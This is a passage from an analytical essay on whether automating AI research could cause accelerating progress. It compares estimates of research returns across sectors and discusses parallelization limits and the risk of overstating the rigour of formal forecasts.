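Even a perfect count of AI copies could be the wrong measure of research effort. Tadepalli objects that if more copies could always make up for less ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

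In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company ends up with an enormous number of AI researchers waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no labour. Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Returns were lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of his simulations. A single r borrowed from another sector can at best describe efficiency, because nothing in corn or transistor research corresponds to the growing share of research tasks that AI can automate.

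For most sectors, η has no meaning. Borrowing the r of 0.2 for crop seeds assumes that a doubling of AI labour is as hard to achieve, relative to the one before it, as a doubling of bushels per acre. There is no evidence for that equivalence. If one doubling of corn yields were comparable to three doublings of software, the borrowed r would be 0.6, and if it were comparable to ten, r would be 2.

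Computer hardware comes closest to having the right unit. When the price of computing power halves, a company with a fixed budget can run twice as many AI researchers, so η is 1 for computations per dollar. Davidson's estimates of r for hardware on this measure were between 5 and 7, before any discount for labour. Transistor density is a less direct measure, because doubling the number of transistors doesn't always double the amount of useful calculation. A suitable unit makes the hardware estimate easier to interpret, but it isn't evidence that software research is as productive as hardware research.

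### More researchers than any sector has ever added

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. The company has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that a day of expert work takes that many tokens, and that AI systems as good as experts would need no more computing power to run than today's. The true number could be ten times higher or lower.

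A company that now employs 2,000 researchers would increase its workforce 10,000-fold, or by about 13 doublings. Research effort doubled about four and a half times in the US economy over seven decades, and about four times in the chip industry over four decades. Extrapolated to 13 more doublings, the law of motion implies that progress would be 100 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and 10,000 times as fast if λ is 1. The sector data cover too few doublings to check either figure.

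Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this extrapolation must fail at some point. A λ below 1 allows for crowding, but it still implies that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are. With enough researchers, a technology would then improve arbitrarily fast.

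Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to cut costs at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

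He calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results. One example of this technology is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

Two limits apply to AI research in particular. Many steps of an experiment have to wait for earlier steps, so more chips let a company run more experiments without finishing any one of them sooner. A million AI researchers also need a million different tasks and ways to learn from one another's results.

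To add this ceiling to the law of motion, suppose each doubling of software raises the ceiling on usable research effort by φ doublings. If φ is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the usual condition still applies. If φ is below 1, the ceiling eventually limits research effort, and progress keeps accelerating only if φ · r is above 1. That requires a φ above about 0.7 if r is 1.4, but only above 0.2 if r is 5.

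Trammell describes three cases. The conventional result holds if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

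We can't estimate φ from data on chips, crops and the whole economy. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than the ability to organise them, so the sector estimates probably come from periods when the ceiling didn't matter. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion from a fixed stock of hardware, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce one. His argument therefore weakens the evidence for acceleration from the high r for chips, but not the evidence against it from the low r for agriculture.

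The ceiling could still be very high for AI. Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. That might cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work at once. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams, although copies of today's systems tend to share the same biases.

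He proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They could see at what group size agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The test would have to separate crowding from fishing out, because a larger group that makes faster progress also reaches the harder problems sooner.

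### Pooling the sectors: an illustration

Statisticians usually form a prior from several past cases rather than one. The following calculation does this with the sector estimates, starting with the original values of r before any of the conversions. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

One way to build a prior is to assume that each sector's r is a random draw from a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling are steps of equal size. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates for the whole economy (0.3), US agriculture (0.45), transistors per chip (5) and semiconductor TFP (2.5) gives a median of 1.1. The estimates differ so much that the 90% range extends about ninefold in either direction, from 0.12 to 10. This prior is therefore of almost no help in judging whether r for AI software is above 1.

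The sector estimate can then be combined with direct evidence. Tadepalli lists an estimate by Ho and Whitfill of 1.26 for computer vision, with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse square of its standard deviation, which on the logarithmic scale is 1.35 for the sectors and 0.32 for computer vision. The sectors therefore get only about 5% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.25, almost the same as for computer vision alone. Using the older computer-vision estimate of 1.4, with an equally wide interval, would give about 1.4.

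A forecaster who thinks software is less like chips might instead pool the estimates for the whole economy, US agriculture and crop seeds (0.2). The median is then 0.3, and the 90% range is only about twofold in either direction because the three values are close together. The sectors now get 39% of the weight, which lowers the combined estimate to 0.72. Using Ho and Whitfill's higher estimate for language models, 1.89, would raise it only to 0.9.

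The next table repeats both calculations with an α of 0.5. Two rows convert only the sector values, assuming that the computer-vision estimate already measured the returns to labour alone. Two others also convert the computer-vision estimate, assuming that computing power had grown as fast as the number of researchers.

| Sectors pooled | Values multiplied by α | Median of the sectors | Combined with computer vision | Chance that r is above 1 |
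|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, US agriculture, transistors, semiconductor TFP | None | 1.1 | 1.25 | 76% |
| Economy, US agriculture, transistors, semiconductor TFP | Sectors | 0.57 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Economy, US agriculture, transistors, semiconductor TFP | Sectors and computer vision | 0.57 | 0.63 | 7% |
| Economy, US agriculture, crop seeds | None | 0.3 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Economy, US agriculture, crop seeds | Sectors | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1% |
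| Economy, US agriculture, crop seeds | Sectors and computer vision | 0.15 | 0.36 | below 1% |

Without any conversion, the choice of sectors determines whether the estimate for AI software is above or below 1. Justifying that choice requires an argument about whether AI software is more like chips or farming, which can't be derived from the arithmetic.

If we apply the labour correction only to the sectors, it barely changes the combined estimate for the group with chips, because the sectors get so little weight. Applying it to computer vision too brings the combined estimate below 1 for both groups. However, Davidson and Houlden double r for image recognition because more efficient training also makes models more capable. That doubling would exactly cancel an α of 0.5 and return the combined estimates to 1.2 and 0.55. We have no similar factor for agriculture or the whole economy.

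The probabilities in the last column look far too certain, because three values can't tell us much about how widely r varies between technologies. For example, the group with crop seeds, on its own, puts the chance that r is above 1 at less than 0.2%.

Part of the problem is the small sample. A standard correction is to replace the bell curve with Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails. This widens the 90% range from twofold to about fourfold for the group with crop seeds, and from ninefold to about 35-fold for the group with chips. Combining the wider ranges with the unconverted computer-vision estimate raises the result for the group with crop seeds from 0.72 to about 1.05, moving it across the threshold without any new evidence.

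Even this correction wrongly assumes that the values are independent. Transistor counts and semiconductor TFP describe the same industry and much of the same research. Crop yields and agricultural TFP come largely from the same farms, and TFP for the whole economy includes both farms and chipmakers. The close agreement between the values for crop seeds and agriculture is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated technologies would be.

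The sector estimates also share a method. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout and usually divided spending by wages, so a mistake in either choice could affect every sector. For example, correcting for the falling ability of researchers raises all three values in the group with crop seeds, and increases their median from 0.3 to 0.42. Averaging more sectors would not remove such an error.

### Do formal estimates hide guesswork?

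In online discussions of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one critic made the broader complaint that its detail and apparent rigour were out of proportion to the evidence. Davidson and Houlden guess, for instance, that learning methods better than the brain's could improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the top of the range wasn't 300, or 3 million, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Another critic compared such work to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its sides are known only to within 10%.

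Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He agreed that the estimate of how far software can improve is especially speculative, and that its range should probably be wider. But he defended writing the model down because doing so makes the reasoning easier to inspect, shows what the assumptions imply, and lets anyone who disagrees put in different numbers. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts and added more warnings.

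Davidson is right that leaving out the mathematics would not improve the guesses. Without the pooling calculation, for example, it would be hard to see that the labour correction matters more when applied to computer vision than to the sectors. But the critics are right that people can mistake the results for measurements. The estimated chance drops from 76% to 10% if the forecaster replaces two series on chips with one on seeds.

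Tadepalli handles the problem well. Both of his conditions for an intelligence explosion hold in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He uses the simulations mainly to identify which measurement would help most. Knowing how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.
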